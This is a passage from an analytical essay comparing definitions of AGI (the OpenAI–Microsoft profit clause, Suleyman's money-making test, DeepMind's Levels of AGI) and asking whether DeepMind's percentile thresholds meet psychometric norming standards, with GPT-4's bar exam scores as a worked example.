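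Nadella seems to have meant this as a challenge to people who announce AGI based on benchmark scores, and it works quite well as one. As a contract term, it would have suited Microsoft, which could have kept its rights until the whole world economy changed.

Suleyman's test involves much less money than the contract. It gives an AI system several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. Suleyman later had a direct interest in the contract as the head of Microsoft's AI work, where he reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its contractual obligations.

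Suleyman's test has a deadline and a clear result, and it doesn't need a forecast. It also tests autonomy better than a profit forecast does, because the system has to find an opportunity, deal with other people and recover from mistakes. OpenAI could make large profits from a chatbot that only responds to questions, but that chatbot wouldn't grow Suleyman's $100,000 on its own.

One success might be luck, however. A system that gambled the $100,000 in a fair game could have a 10% chance of reaching $1,000,000. An evaluator could therefore repeat the test. In ten independent attempts, the system would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of succeeding at least five times by luck. Ten attempts would put $1 million at risk, which isn't much for a large AI company.

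The narrowness of the task is harder to deal with. A system could pass by being very good at trading shares or selling phone cases, without being able to do most other work. A capable system could also fail because of competition. If thousands of copies tried to sell phone cases at once, most would probably lose money, even though each was as capable as the first one that succeeded.

All three tests measure money, but many systems would pass one and fail another. A good trading program might easily pass Suleyman's test but never come close to making $100 billion, because large trades move prices against the trader. A system that could generate $100 billion over several years might have no visible effect on global growth, because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of one year's world output.

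### Was the clause only about finance?

The simplest explanation of the profit condition is that it protected Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, and nobody could say exactly what AGI was. A threshold equal to the maximum profits owed to early investors made it harder for OpenAI to end those rights before it had technology valuable enough to pay those profits. Adding up return caps and raising the total by 20% a year would have served no purpose in a measure of intelligence.

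The later history also supports this reading. The companies changed the terms when they were negotiating over control, revenue and access, and they ended AGI's role without announcing any discovery about what AGI was. They needed a definition because they had already signed a contract that depended on one, though their chief executives didn't seem to think much of the concept. In 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella described claiming such a milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as The Decoder points out.

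But a financial term can still show what the people who agreed to it cared about. In 2019, according to the ruling on FindLaw, OpenAI promised that its for-profit company would put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". The original clause fitted that promise because it let the non-profit's board remove AGI from Microsoft's exclusive license. If the profit condition was an additional requirement, the board could no longer have removed a system that was better than people at most work unless it could also make investors their maximum profit, even though the original clause was meant to cover such a system.

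OpenAI could reply that it could not have pursued the mission without the money. It needed a great deal of computing power, and Nadella told the court that Microsoft had taken risks when nobody else was willing to. The condition also did not guarantee investors their returns, because it required only the ability to generate them. Microsoft could therefore have lost its exclusive rights before it had received most of its $92 billion.

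The clause is therefore fairly good evidence that, in 2023, OpenAI was willing to weaken a protection for its mission in return for investment. It is poor evidence that anyone at either company equated intelligence with profit, because the contract still defined AGI in the charter's words, and the profit condition mainly affected when Microsoft would have to give something up.

The condition is based on profit, so it has little to do with labor economics. A labor economist valuing an AI system's work might ask what people earn for the same tasks, or how much more a business could produce with the system's help. Profit is what the owner keeps after paying costs, and it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price. If a client paid $1 for an AI system to translate a lease, instead of $300 for a human translator, most of the benefit would go to the client, and only the company's profit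 on that $1 would count towards AGI.

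## How do DeepMind's Levels of AGI work?

DeepMind's scale gives an AI system a rating instead of a yes-or-no answer on whether it is AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the scale in *Levels of AGI* in November 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. The scale has two axes. "Performance" is how the system compares with people at a given task, and "generality" is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given standard.

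Performance has six levels but generality has only two. A "narrow" system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a "general" one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues filled the resulting grid with examples from 2023 and earlier:

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
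| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
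| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Not yet achieved |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". DeepMind's researchers renamed it "Exceptional" in 2025 but kept the same threshold, so "Virtuoso AGI" in older papers means the same as "Exceptional AGI".

Only Levels 2 to 4 are defined by percentiles of skilled adults. To rate a system's English writing at those levels, an evaluator would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison is with an unskilled person at Level 1 and with all humans at Level 5. Level 0 involves no comparison because it is for systems that aren't AI. A calculator is therefore Level 0, even though it is better at arithmetic than any human.

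The levels also cover very unequal ranges of skill. In chess, Level 4 starts at the 99th percentile of adults who play. A player at that percentile is probably a strong amateur, who would lose nearly every game to a grandmaster. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but is also rated Level 4, perhaps because it lost one of the six games.

Level 5 includes tasks that people can't do, since any system that can do them outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

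The generality axis is much cruder than the performance axis because it has only two categories. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose several levels of generality for AI agents. Their objection seems right, because a system that is excellent at 40 out of 100 very different tasks would probably have to go in the same category as a chess program.

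### The six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, which they think any good definition should follow:

1. Capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Generality and performance. A system that attempts everything but is often wrong doesn't qualify.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary. Metacognitive skills, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help, are necessary.
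4. Potential, not deployment. A system has to show that it can do the tasks, but nobody has to put it to use.
5. Ecological validity. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Intermediate levels let people discuss progress and risks along the way.

Morris and colleagues see a problem with how OpenAI's charter relies on economically valuable work to define AGI. Their fifth principle avoids this problem by also counting social and artistic value.

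### Potential, not deployment

The fourth principle is the main difference between this scale and the economic ones. Suppose a company builds a system that is better than 90% of professionals at law, accounting, diagnosis and nearly all other work that doesn't need a body. The company keeps it on an isolated computer for two years while checking that it is safe. The system is an Expert AGI on DeepMind's scale as soon as it passes the tests of its abilities. But it has earned no money and replaced no workers, and it would have no effect on global economic growth, which is Nadella's measure. It also couldn't attempt Suleyman's test, because that requires trading with people.

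Morris and colleagues argue that requiring a system to be deployed before it counts as AGI would add non-technical obstacles. A law against AI doctors, for example, would lower a system's rating without making it worse at medicine. They also mention ethical and safety concerns. The requirement would give a company that wanted to claim AGI a reason to release its system early. For dangerous skills, such as advanced biochemistry, they recommend testing in a sealed-off environment.

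The principle doesn't separate DeepMind's scale from every economic definition, since the charter and the reported profit condition also concern what a system could do. But if a competitor released an identical system for free, an Expert AGI could lose its ability to make profits, and its level on DeepMind's scale wouldn't change.

A system's potential can be hard to judge because what it can do may depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but think it may be only Competent in practice, since most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. Skilled prompt writers were selling theirs online. The paper concludes that benchmarks should measure deployed performance rather than idealized performance, which fits awkwardly with its principle about potential. A trial in which ordinary people use the system under realistic conditions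 would probably satisfy both, but the result would partly reflect the users' skill.

Autonomy is also separate from the rating. Morris and colleagues measure it on a second scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can choose a lower one. A system that only answered questions could therefore be AGI on DeepMind's scale, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

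### One system, three ratings

A general system gets its level from its minimum performance over "most" tasks. To see how this works, consider an invented system and an invented benchmark of ten tasks:

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a business letter | 99 | Exceptional |
| Recalling case law | 99 | Exceptional |
| Writing a short program | 96 | Expert |
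| Solving calculus problems | 94 | Expert |
| Summarizing a long report | 92 | Expert |
| Planning a budget | 91 | Expert |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 70 | Competent |
| Diagnosing a patient from written notes | 60 | Competent |
| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 30 | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 15 | Emerging |

With the tasks in order from best to worst, the overall rating is the system's level in a single row, and which row depends on how many tasks count as "most." If "most" means six out of ten, the rating comes from the sixth row, budgeting, and the system is an Expert AGI. If it means eight, the rating comes from the eighth row, and the system is a Competent AGI. If it means nine, the rating comes from board games, where the system is weak, and it is an Emerging AGI, the same rating that ChatGPT got in 2023.

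Morris and colleagues don't choose between these rules. They write of "most" tasks and of passing "the majority" of a benchmark, but in a footnote they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They reason that people count as generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities. They also ask whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. If metacognitive tasks were compulsory, the invented system would be Emerging even under the six-task rule, because its two worst tasks are both metacognitive.

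Since the rating depends on one row, most changes to the system don't affect its rating. The system could become the best in the world at its five strongest tasks and stay at the same level under all three rules. But under the six-task rule, it would drop from Expert to Competent if its budgeting fell from the 91st percentile to the 89th.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Suppose the testers replaced the one business letter with eleven letters in different languages, and the system translated them all equally well. It would then reach the 50th percentile on eighteen of the benchmark's twenty tasks. Under a 90% rule, it would move from Emerging to Competent even though its abilities hadn't changed. Counting economists' tasks in O\*NET has the same problem, and "most" is no easier to define here than in the charter.

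The criteria for reaching a level and for failing it can also conflict. Morris and colleagues say that finding "several" tasks that people can typically do, but a system can't, is enough to show that the system isn't AGI at a given level. On a benchmark of a thousand tasks, a system could pass 950 and still fail 50 that most people find easy. It would qualify because it passed the large majority of the tasks, but it would also be disqualified because it failed far more than several.

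Morris and colleagues recognize that a single level hides differences between a system's skills, and they recommend that developers publish the system's performance levels across different tasks. The order in which a system acquires its skills could matter for safety, for example if it became very good at chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning. Two systems with the same overall level could differ in this way.

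### No benchmark, and ratings by estimate

Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark because they thought developing one was too complex for a single paper and needed people from many organizations and disciplines. They would like a "living" benchmark that people keep adding tasks to, including some open-ended tasks that need human judgment.

*Levels of AGI* also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggests that the answer probably varies by task. It would probably compare a self-driving car with a person whose car has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative. This seems sensible for cars, but it could be a problem for other tasks. If an AI system were tested against accountants who could use the same system, each accountant could hand in its answer, so nobody would need to score below it. If a percentile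 is the share of people who score lower, the system could be at the 0th percentile however good it was. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), would give people and AI systems the same tools.

The entries in the grid are estimates because there is no benchmark. Morris and colleagues describe them as approximations, based on published descriptions of the systems and experience of using them. Some are rather loose. For example, Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people could draw. But the scale requires a comparison with people who can draw, and even an illustrator at the 10th percentile of working illustrators draws better than most people.

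*Levels of AGI* rates ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as they were in September 2023. It rates them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 revision still rates AI as "Emerging", not "Competent". But the grid still uses the old examples, so it is a poor guide to what later models can do.

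### Where the scale came from

Morris and colleagues say they modeled their scale on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Those levels run from 0, for a car with no automation, to 5, for one that drives itself everywhere. They gave regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary, and Morris and colleagues hope their scale will do the same for AGI.

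DeepMind mainly borrowed the format of SAE's driving automation levels, with six numbered levels starting at "none". The SAE levels describe how much of the driving the car does and when a person has to take over. They don't rank the car against other drivers by percentile, so a Level 5 car could in principle drive worse than a careful human. DeepMind's separate autonomy scale, which runs from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous AI", is much closer to the SAE levels than its performance scale is.

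Two of the level names, "competent" and "expert", also appear in the five stages of skill acquisition that the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described in the 1980s, which run from novice to expert. Morris and colleagues don't cite them or anyone else on stages of skill acquisition, and both words are ordinary enough that the overlap may be a coincidence.

The paper's reference list also contains nothing about test norms. It includes some psychology, such as Howard Gardner's book on multiple intelligences, a 2006 article by Demetriou and Kazi on self-awareness and general intelligence, and research on metacognition. Two other entries are about testing machines: François Chollet's 2019 paper on how to measure intelligence, and a study of personality tests given to language models. These sources are relevant to which abilities to test and whether human tests suit computers, but none explains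 how to get a percentile or why the thresholds should be 50, 90 and 99. The percentiles therefore probably came from everyday usage.

### How DeepMind has used the 99th percentile

The scale's most important use so far is in DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) planned for Level 4 systems, which perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They found it plausible that developers would build such systems by 2030. The plan covers chatbots, agents and AI systems that help to improve AI, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

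Comparing AI systems with skilled people makes some sense, because skilled people check the systems' work. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as a system becomes more capable than its supervisors, so part of their plan is to have AI systems help people by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. They hope this will work for systems moderately more capable than the overseer, even if it fails for a superintelligence.

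But the exact percentile matters little to the plan, which would probably have been the same if Level 4 had been the 98th percentile. Writing the plan did not require testing any skilled adults. Shah and colleagues call the level illustrative and say that no single level marks where the dangers begin, since different harms require different abilities. DeepMind decides on safeguards against misuse by testing for particular dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

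DeepMind hasn't kept to one standard, either. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that launched the plan, cites the Levels but defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is much easier to meet than Level 4. Legg, who helped write the Levels, has since used a simpler scale without percentiles. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence comes after that.

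### OpenAI's stages and Anthropic's Nobel Prize winners

OpenAI showed employees its own five-stage scale in July 2024, Bloomberg reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. An agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, according to PYMNTS, and AI at the top stage can do the work of an entire organization. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

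These stages are different kinds of task for an AI system, not percentiles, and a system could manage a later one without being very good at an earlier one. For example, an agent that spends three days rebooking flights doesn't need to reason like a scientist. Only the "reasoners" stage has a human comparison group. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quotes the standard as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate "who doesn't have access to any tools". OpenAI therefore settled the question about tools that DeepMind left open, but it didn't say whether the person is a typical or an outstanding doctorate holder.

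Goldman also points out that AGI is not on the list, so it is unclear which stage would meet the charter's definition. The top stage may be well past it. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the higher stages describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI, and indeed no human can do the work of a whole organization.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) described systems whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Amodei, uses a slightly more demanding definition. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his earlier description of a model that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". The model must also do remote work more skillfully than the most capable people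 in the world, which is closer to DeepMind's Level 5 than to Level 4. Unlike DeepMind, Amodei includes speed and quantity in his definition, with millions of copies each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Anthropic's Nobel comparison can be roughly converted to a percentile. In a field with a million researchers, 10,000 are at or above the 99th percentile. At most three people can share a science prize each year, so the field might have a hundred living laureates. If they were the hundred best researchers, Anthropic's standard would be around the 99.99th percentile.

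Anthropic's comparison to Nobel Prize winners conveys that a system is extremely good, but it isn't a percentile scale. Nobel committees reward particular discoveries, often decades later, and don't rank researchers. A laureate may have been lucky or may no longer be at her best. Anthropic's examples of disciplines are biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and the last three have no Nobel Prize. Of the three companies' schemes, only DeepMind's uses percentiles, and only for three of its six levels.

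## Is "percentile of skilled adults" a psychometric norm?

In psychometrics, a percentile comes from the scores of people who took a test. Morris and colleagues didn't test any skilled adults, so their "90th percentile of skilled adults" isn't a norm. Testing skilled adults could produce one, but it would take a lot of work, and the result might not mean what people expect.

### How an intelligence test gets its norms

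The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is one of the main IQ tests for adults. Pearson published the fifth edition (WAIS-5) in 2024. The test consists of several subtests and takes 45 minutes to an hour.

To norm a test, a publisher first has to define the population. For the WAIS-5, this is people in the United States aged 16 to 90. The American testing profession's rules for norms are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) have published together since 1966. One rule, quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, is that the population should include the people with whom test users will ordinarily want to compare their own examinees.

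The publisher then needs a sample that resembles the population. Pearson collected its data in 2023 and 2024 and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables. If graduates had been twice as common in the sample as in the country, the norms would have been too demanding, and an average person would have looked below average. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, a study of how scores change with age, divided 1,660 adults from this sample into 11 age groups.

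The *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), from the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), gives its top rating for representativeness only to random samples. It usually rates a norm group of fewer than 200 people as too small and one of 1,000 or more as excellent. A small sample can locate the average fairly well, but it contains very few people near the top or bottom, where important decisions are often made. EFPA accepts smaller groups if the publisher estimates the norms for all ages together, because each age group then adds information about the neighboring ones.

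Everyone in the norm group has to take the same test under the same conditions. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) describes the usual arrangements, such as a quiet room and instructions that the examiner reads word for word. An examiner who adds a hint may overestimate a person's ability, because nobody in the norm group got that hint.

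The publisher must also measure how much error the scores contain. It can test the same people twice, compare two versions of the test, or have several judges mark the same answers. For people tested twice, EFPA suggests treating a correlation below 0.6 between the first and second scores as inadequate and one of 0.8 or more as excellent. It raises both thresholds by 0.1 when something important, such as a job, depends on the result.

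Converting raw scores into percentiles makes sense only after that. An IQ score also shows where a person ranks, but on a scale where the average is 100 and 115 is at about the 84th percentile.

Norms also go out of date. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), so anyone who took a test with old norms got an inflated score. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) questions whether psychologists should keep making the usual correction of three points per decade, although its sample was small. The correction can be important because American courts consider IQ scores in some death penalty cases.

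The American standards make publishers responsible for renewing norms often enough to keep the scores accurate, but set no deadline. EFPA rates norms less than 10 years old as excellent and norms 20 or more years old as inadequate, but it acknowledges that psychologists don't agree on how long norms last.

### Scores that don't need a norm group

A criterion-referenced score, such as the result of a driving test, doesn't need a norm group, but somebody still has to choose the fixed standard. EFPA describes two ways to do this. Experts can decide what score a competent person should get, and EFPA wants at least 5 judges for this, preferably 15 or more. Researchers can also find out which score predicts something outside the test. For example, a hospital choosing an AI system to transcribe doctors' notes might allow one error in 2,000 words because it had found that a higher error rate led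 to mistakes in treatment. Meeting this standard would be enough even for a system at the 30th percentile of human transcribers, and necessary even for one at the 90th.

The Remote Labor Index is partly criterion-referenced, because its evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. But they also compare that work with a freelancer's.

A definition of AGI based on fixed standards would need a pass mark for every task, and the one for translation might be much stricter than the one for accounting. Percentiles seem to avoid this problem, since the 90th percentile is the same rank among translators as among accountants. That may be why they appealed to DeepMind.

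### Does DeepMind's scale follow the steps?

| Step | What psychometricians expect | What the Levels of AGI provide |
|---|---|---|
| Define the population | A clear description of who belongs | "Skilled adults", with English writing as an example |
| Draw a sample | Preferably at random, with at least 200 people | No sample |
| Give everyone the same test | Fixed questions and conditions | No benchmark, and no decision about tools |
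| Check reliability | An estimate of the error in the scores | No scores to check |
| Convert scores to percentiles | A table based on the sample | Estimates of where some systems belong |
| Renew the norms | New data, or evidence that the old data still apply | No date for the comparison group |

DeepMind's scale comes closest to defining the population, but Morris and colleagues give only one example, English writing. It is unclear who would count as skilled at translating contracts from Portuguese. The group could include everyone who speaks both languages well, or only people who translate contracts for a living, and a system would probably rank much higher in the first group than in the second.

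Testers would need a rule for deciding who is skilled enough to be in the norm group. They could require a license or some years of experience, as OpenAI did for GDPval, or set a pass mark on a qualifying test. Either rule is a fixed standard, so the percentile scale still needs something like a criterion-referenced test to select the norm group for each task.

Testing for the high levels also requires large samples. If testers compared a system exactly at the 99th percentile of a skill with 200 skilled adults, two of the adults would beat it on average. But about one time in seven, nobody would, and the system would look better than everyone. About one time in twenty, at least five people would beat it, which would put it at the 97.5th percentile or lower and reduce its rating from Exceptional to Expert. With 1,000 people, the estimate would nearly always fall between the 98th and 99.7th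 percentiles.

Testing that many people would be expensive. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks, with 200 people doing each one, would need 200,000 test sessions. At seven hours per session, the average for GDPval's tasks, the norms would take 1.4 million hours of skilled work, or about 700 people working full time for a year. OpenAI avoided this cost in GDPval by using only one professional per task.

The "living" benchmark that Morris and colleagues want would make it harder for AI developers to prepare for a fixed list of tasks, but each new task would need its own norms. EFPA warns that norms may become inadequate if a publisher substantially changes the test after collecting them. Psychometricians can make different versions of a test comparable by repeating some questions in each. A similar method might work for this benchmark, though it would be harder with tasks as different as tax law and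 sculpture.

It is unclear how often DeepMind's norms would need renewing, but AI itself might quickly make them outdated. If translators got less practice because AI did most of the translation, the average translator might get worse, and an unchanged system's percentile would rise. But if the weaker translators left the profession, the average might improve, and the percentile would fall. An AI system's rating shouldn't depend on changes among translators, so testers would probably have to compare new systems with the professionals of a fixed year.

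All of these problems except the cost have fairly good solutions. But until somebody applies them, "90th percentile of skilled adults" has about the same standing as the three engineers' claim about their translation software.

### How much the reference group matters

Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults have a skill. If a system beats 60 of them and the 900 who don't, it is at the 60th percentile of skilled adults but the 96th percentile of all adults, because it beats 960 of the 1,000.

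More generally, if a share $s$ of adults have the skill and the system beats everyone who doesn't, then

$$P_{\text{all}} = 1 - s\,(1 - P_{\text{skilled}})$$

where $P_{\text{skilled}}$ and $P_{\text{all}}$ are the shares of skilled adults and of all adults that it beats. DeepMind's thresholds then correspond to these percentiles of all adults:

| Level | Percentile of skilled adults | If 90% of adults have the skill | If 10% have it | If 1% have it |
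|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50 | 55 | 95 | 99.5 |
| Expert | 90 | 91 | 99 | 99.9 |
| Exceptional | 99 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.99 |

It hardly matters whether testers compare a system with skilled adults or with the whole population when the skill is a common one, such as reading. But for a rare skill, such as reading X-rays, a system that was only Competent on DeepMind's scale would be better than nearly everyone in the population. A company could truthfully announce either percentile, and most readers wouldn't know how different they are.

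Even on the WAIS-5, the same performance can get two different scores. The ordinary scores compare an examinee with people of about her own age, but the sample report from Pearson (2024) has another column that compares her with people aged 20 to 34. A 75-year-old woman could be average for her age on a timed puzzle but well below average compared with the younger group.

An old result for OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much this can matter in practice. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared that score with the scores of several groups of people:

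| Comparison group | GPT-4's approximate percentile |
|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | 90th |
| People who took it in July | 68th |
| People who took it for the first time | 62nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th |

The February group is weak because most of its members are retaking the exam after failing in July. The July group is stronger but still includes some people who have failed before.

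Simple arithmetic explains the final drop. By Martínez's estimate, GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time takers, and about 31% of first-time takers scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Without them, 69% of the group is left, and GPT-4 beat 31 of those 69 percentage points, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of those who passed, but in his detailed table that is the figure for a score of 300.)

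These percentiles are estimates, because the exam's administrators don't publish official ones. For the last two groups, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve. He doubts GPT-4's essay score, since the graders didn't use the official marking guide or report any training in marking bar exams. Taking that score as given, he puts GPT-4's essays at only about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

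GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result doesn't show how well current AI systems understand law. But it shows that changing the norm group can halve a percentile even when the answers stay the same. For legal questions, DeepMind's "skilled adults" would presumably mean lawyers, and the closest group in the table is the people who passed. GPT-4 would have been Expert at the exam by OpenAI's percentile, but would have narrowly missed Competent by Martínez's percentile for that group.

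### A different norm group for every task

Psychometricians often use separate norms for different kinds of people. *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression Based Norms* gives the example of depression, where men and women need different norms because men tend to under-report symptoms. But a man who fills in a depression questionnaire is compared with men on every question, whereas in the Levels of AGI the comparison group changes with the task. A system is compared with translators at translating, programmers at programming and radiologists at reading scans.

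Almost no human could do well under this rule. Imagine 20 skills, each of which 10% of adults have, and suppose that having one skill makes a person no more likely to have another. The average adult then has two of them. The chance that an adult has at least 11, which is the smallest number that counts as "most", is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.0000007$$

This is about one in 1.4 million. But the Competent level also requires performance at or above the median of the people who have each skill. Only 5% of adults meet that standard for any one skill, so the chance of meeting it for at least 11 skills is about one in two billion, which would be roughly three adults worldwide.

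Real skills aren't independent, which makes the result less extreme. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and someone who can program is more likely than average to know some statistics. Suppose a tenth of adults are fast learners with a 28% chance of having each of the 20 skills, while everyone else has an 8% chance. Then 10% of adults still have each skill, but about one in a thousand has at least 11 of them. That is still only a small fraction of adults, but it is about 1,400 times as many as if the skills were independent.

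Correlation can probably help only to a limited extent, because professional skills take years to learn. A gifted student could perhaps become either a good radiologist or a good patent lawyer, but she can't spend the same ten years on both.

The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. If every adult had all 20 skills and the skills were independent, about 41% of adults would be at or above the median in at least 11 of them. Many people could therefore meet a standard based on reading, remembering and planning, while almost nobody could meet one based on professional work.

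This casts some doubt on Morris and colleagues' view that Competent AGI fits Legg's older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It fits well if the benchmark contains only tasks that most people can do. But if the benchmark includes radiology and contract law, a Competent AGI has to equal the typical specialist in most fields, which is far more than people can typically do.

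A system's overall level therefore isn't a percentile of any group of people, even if its result on each task is one. The scale can still be useful for AI systems, which can learn many professions at once.

The WAIS-5 avoids this problem because the same people take all the subtests, so Pearson can also calculate norms for their combined scores. If scores on ten subtests correlate at 0.5 with one another, someone at the 90th percentile on each is at about the 96th percentile overall, because few people do that well on everything. The same calculation for DeepMind's scale would require the same people to attempt every task, and most of them wouldn't be skilled at most of the tasks.

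### Percentiles give a rank, not a distance

If skill follows a normal curve, DeepMind's step from Competent to Expert is similar in size to its step from Expert to Exceptional, even though the first covers 40 percentile points and the second covers 9. The 50th percentile is at the average, the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and the 99th is 2.33 above it. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The first step is therefore 1.28 standard deviations and the second is 1.05.

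Percentiles can therefore misrepresent how fast AI is improving. A system that improves at a steady rate will seem to move quickly through the middle of the human range and then slow down near the top.

Standard deviations help with this, but they don't make different tasks comparable. An average proofreader might catch 95 out of 100 mistakes, and one at the 99th percentile might catch 99. A programmer at the 99th percentile might finish ten times as much work as an average one. Going from Competent to Exceptional would then be a far bigger improvement for an employer in programming than in proofreading.

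Testers would have the most trouble with Level 5, which requires a system to outperform all humans. If skill follows a normal curve, the best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average in a sample of 1,000 people, and about 4.9 in a sample of a million. A system could beat everyone in the smaller sample and still be worse than hundreds of people in the larger one. Testers could recruit the best people in the world for each task, as chess organizers have done, but for most tasks nobody knows who they are.

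### Advice on comparing AI systems with people

Even a good norm doesn't guarantee that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Morris and colleagues worry that psychological tests given to computers may not resemble anything people value in real life, or may not measure the ability they are supposed to. They suspect that complex, open-ended tasks would be more realistic than adapted versions of traditional intelligence tests, though harder to score. *Levels of AGI* therefore avoids psychometric tests, though it uses percentiles, which are common in psychometric scoring. Later proposals have used such tests, including *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapts established test batteries for AI systems.

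The bar exam shows why validity matters. People take it without books, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 had so much text in its training data that it was effectively taking an open-book exam. He adds that the multiple-choice questions don't resemble what lawyers do at work. A human candidate's good score is at least evidence of several years of legal education, which normally teaches some skills the exam doesn't test, but a language model can get the same score without those skills.

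*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers should report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities, contains some of the basic rules of norming. Under the standard, a developer that compares a model with people should state how many people took part, report their results, and describe any important differences between their test and the model's. If it makes no comparison, it should explain why. STREAM doesn't set a minimum size or quality for the sample, so a developer could comply with a very small group as long as it disclosed the number.

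In 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method much closer to a real norming study. They would give a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions and response format, and calculate the percentage of the sample that each system outperforms. They also want independent auditors to check the tasks and the results.

Identical instructions matter when testing AI systems because a change in the prompt can change the score. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with almost no guidance, it scored at about the 64th percentile of first-time takers. With sample questions and carefully written instructions, it rose to the 87th. Testers therefore have to decide whether to give people the same help, and whether to report a system's typical result or its best one.

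Burnell and colleagues also want testers to estimate the uncertainty in every result. Some of this uncertainty has no real equivalent in a human IQ test, because testers can give an AI system the same task many times and get very different answers. In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but object that the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate, an objection that also applies to Level 5.

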